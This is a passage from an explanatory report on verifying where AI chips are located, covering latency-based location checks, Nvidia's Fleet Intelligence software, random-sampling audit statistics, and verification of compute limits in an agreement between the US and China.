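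Industry has disputed whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

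The principle behind a signal-based check is simple. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the network may have been busy or the cable may take a long route. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but not that it has left.

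Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). They might not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, but they would easily distinguish either from one in Beijing. That is accurate enough for most export-control cases, though not to identify a building.

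Nvidia has begun to use location checks without waiting for a law to require them. On 30 November it said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software judges location from server data and communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and the company has shipped many more since.

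Neither the act nor Nvidia's software would give a monitor a world total. The act covers only chips that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries, but about 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has gone to American sites. Huawei's chips would be outside both systems. Location checks cannot recover chips that smugglers have already moved, and are useful mainly for showing officials which recent exports to ask about.

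### How many records would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors can do what no remote method can, which is to open a rack and read the serial numbers. They cannot check millions of chips, but they do not have to. If they choose records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of records that are false and n is the number of records checked. If 5% are false, each check has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 60 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record.

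| False records | Chance of detection with 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The size of the register hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 60 checks work about as well for 10 million chips as for 10,000. But in a register of 10 million, a problem affecting 1% of chips would involve 100,000 of them, enough for one of the larger training clusters, and 60 checks would more likely than not miss it.

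The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only four in five, the chance of detection in the main example falls from 95% to 91%. It would be a bigger problem if they made all 60 checks at one site to save on travel. False records may be concentrated at a few sites, so 60 good records at one site would be very weak evidence about the others.

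The inspectors also have to choose records at random, and the owner should not know their choice far in advance. The March version of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits, which does not rule out a fixed timetable. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites. There is also a statistical reason for this, because the formula does not hold if the owner can predict which records the inspectors will choose.

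None of this helps with undeclared sites. Suppose a country has 110 large data centres and declares 100 of them, all accurately. Inspectors could visit all 100 and find no errors, but that result would give no evidence about the other ten.

Finding those ten requires a source independent of the owner's declaration. Satellite images and electricity records can help identify large sites. A registry that recorded every chip at the factory would be even better, because comparing it with owners' declarations would show which serial numbers had no declared location. In the Megaspeed case, a similar comparison left about 50,000 imported GPUs without a known site. However, a registry would depend on the chip maker's cooperation, and Huawei has no obligation to give its serial numbers to the United States.

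### Verifying an agreement between countries

An international agreement on AI compute would be harder to check than a national law, because inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host's consent. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that international organisations consider using satellite images as part of verification. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, has its own team of image analysts.

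Horinger shows how much such a team could verify about AI compute. If a treaty limited every site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's central estimate of 81,000 would put Horinger under the limit. But the estimate's interval extends to 141,000, so the other side could neither accuse China of a violation nor rule one out. With a limit of 500,000, Horinger would clearly comply. Negotiators who wanted to rely on images would have to set limits far from the sizes of existing sites, or allow inspections of the doubtful cases.

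The United States and China could instead limit power, which outsiders can estimate with fewer assumptions. But the amount of compute per megawatt depends on the chips. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger work out at about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while a site full of Nvidia's GB200s would have about 1,200. An equal limit on megawatts would therefore allow American companies two and a half times as much compute as Huawei, which China would have little reason to accept. The same limit would also allow both countries more compute as chips improved.

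The chip maker or its government would normally run the software for location checks, so the United States would have to trust Huawei's reports and China would have to trust Nvidia's, unless each side could examine the other's system. The Chip Security Act would let American officials check on chips abroad, but it does not try to give other countries a way to check the much larger number in the United States.
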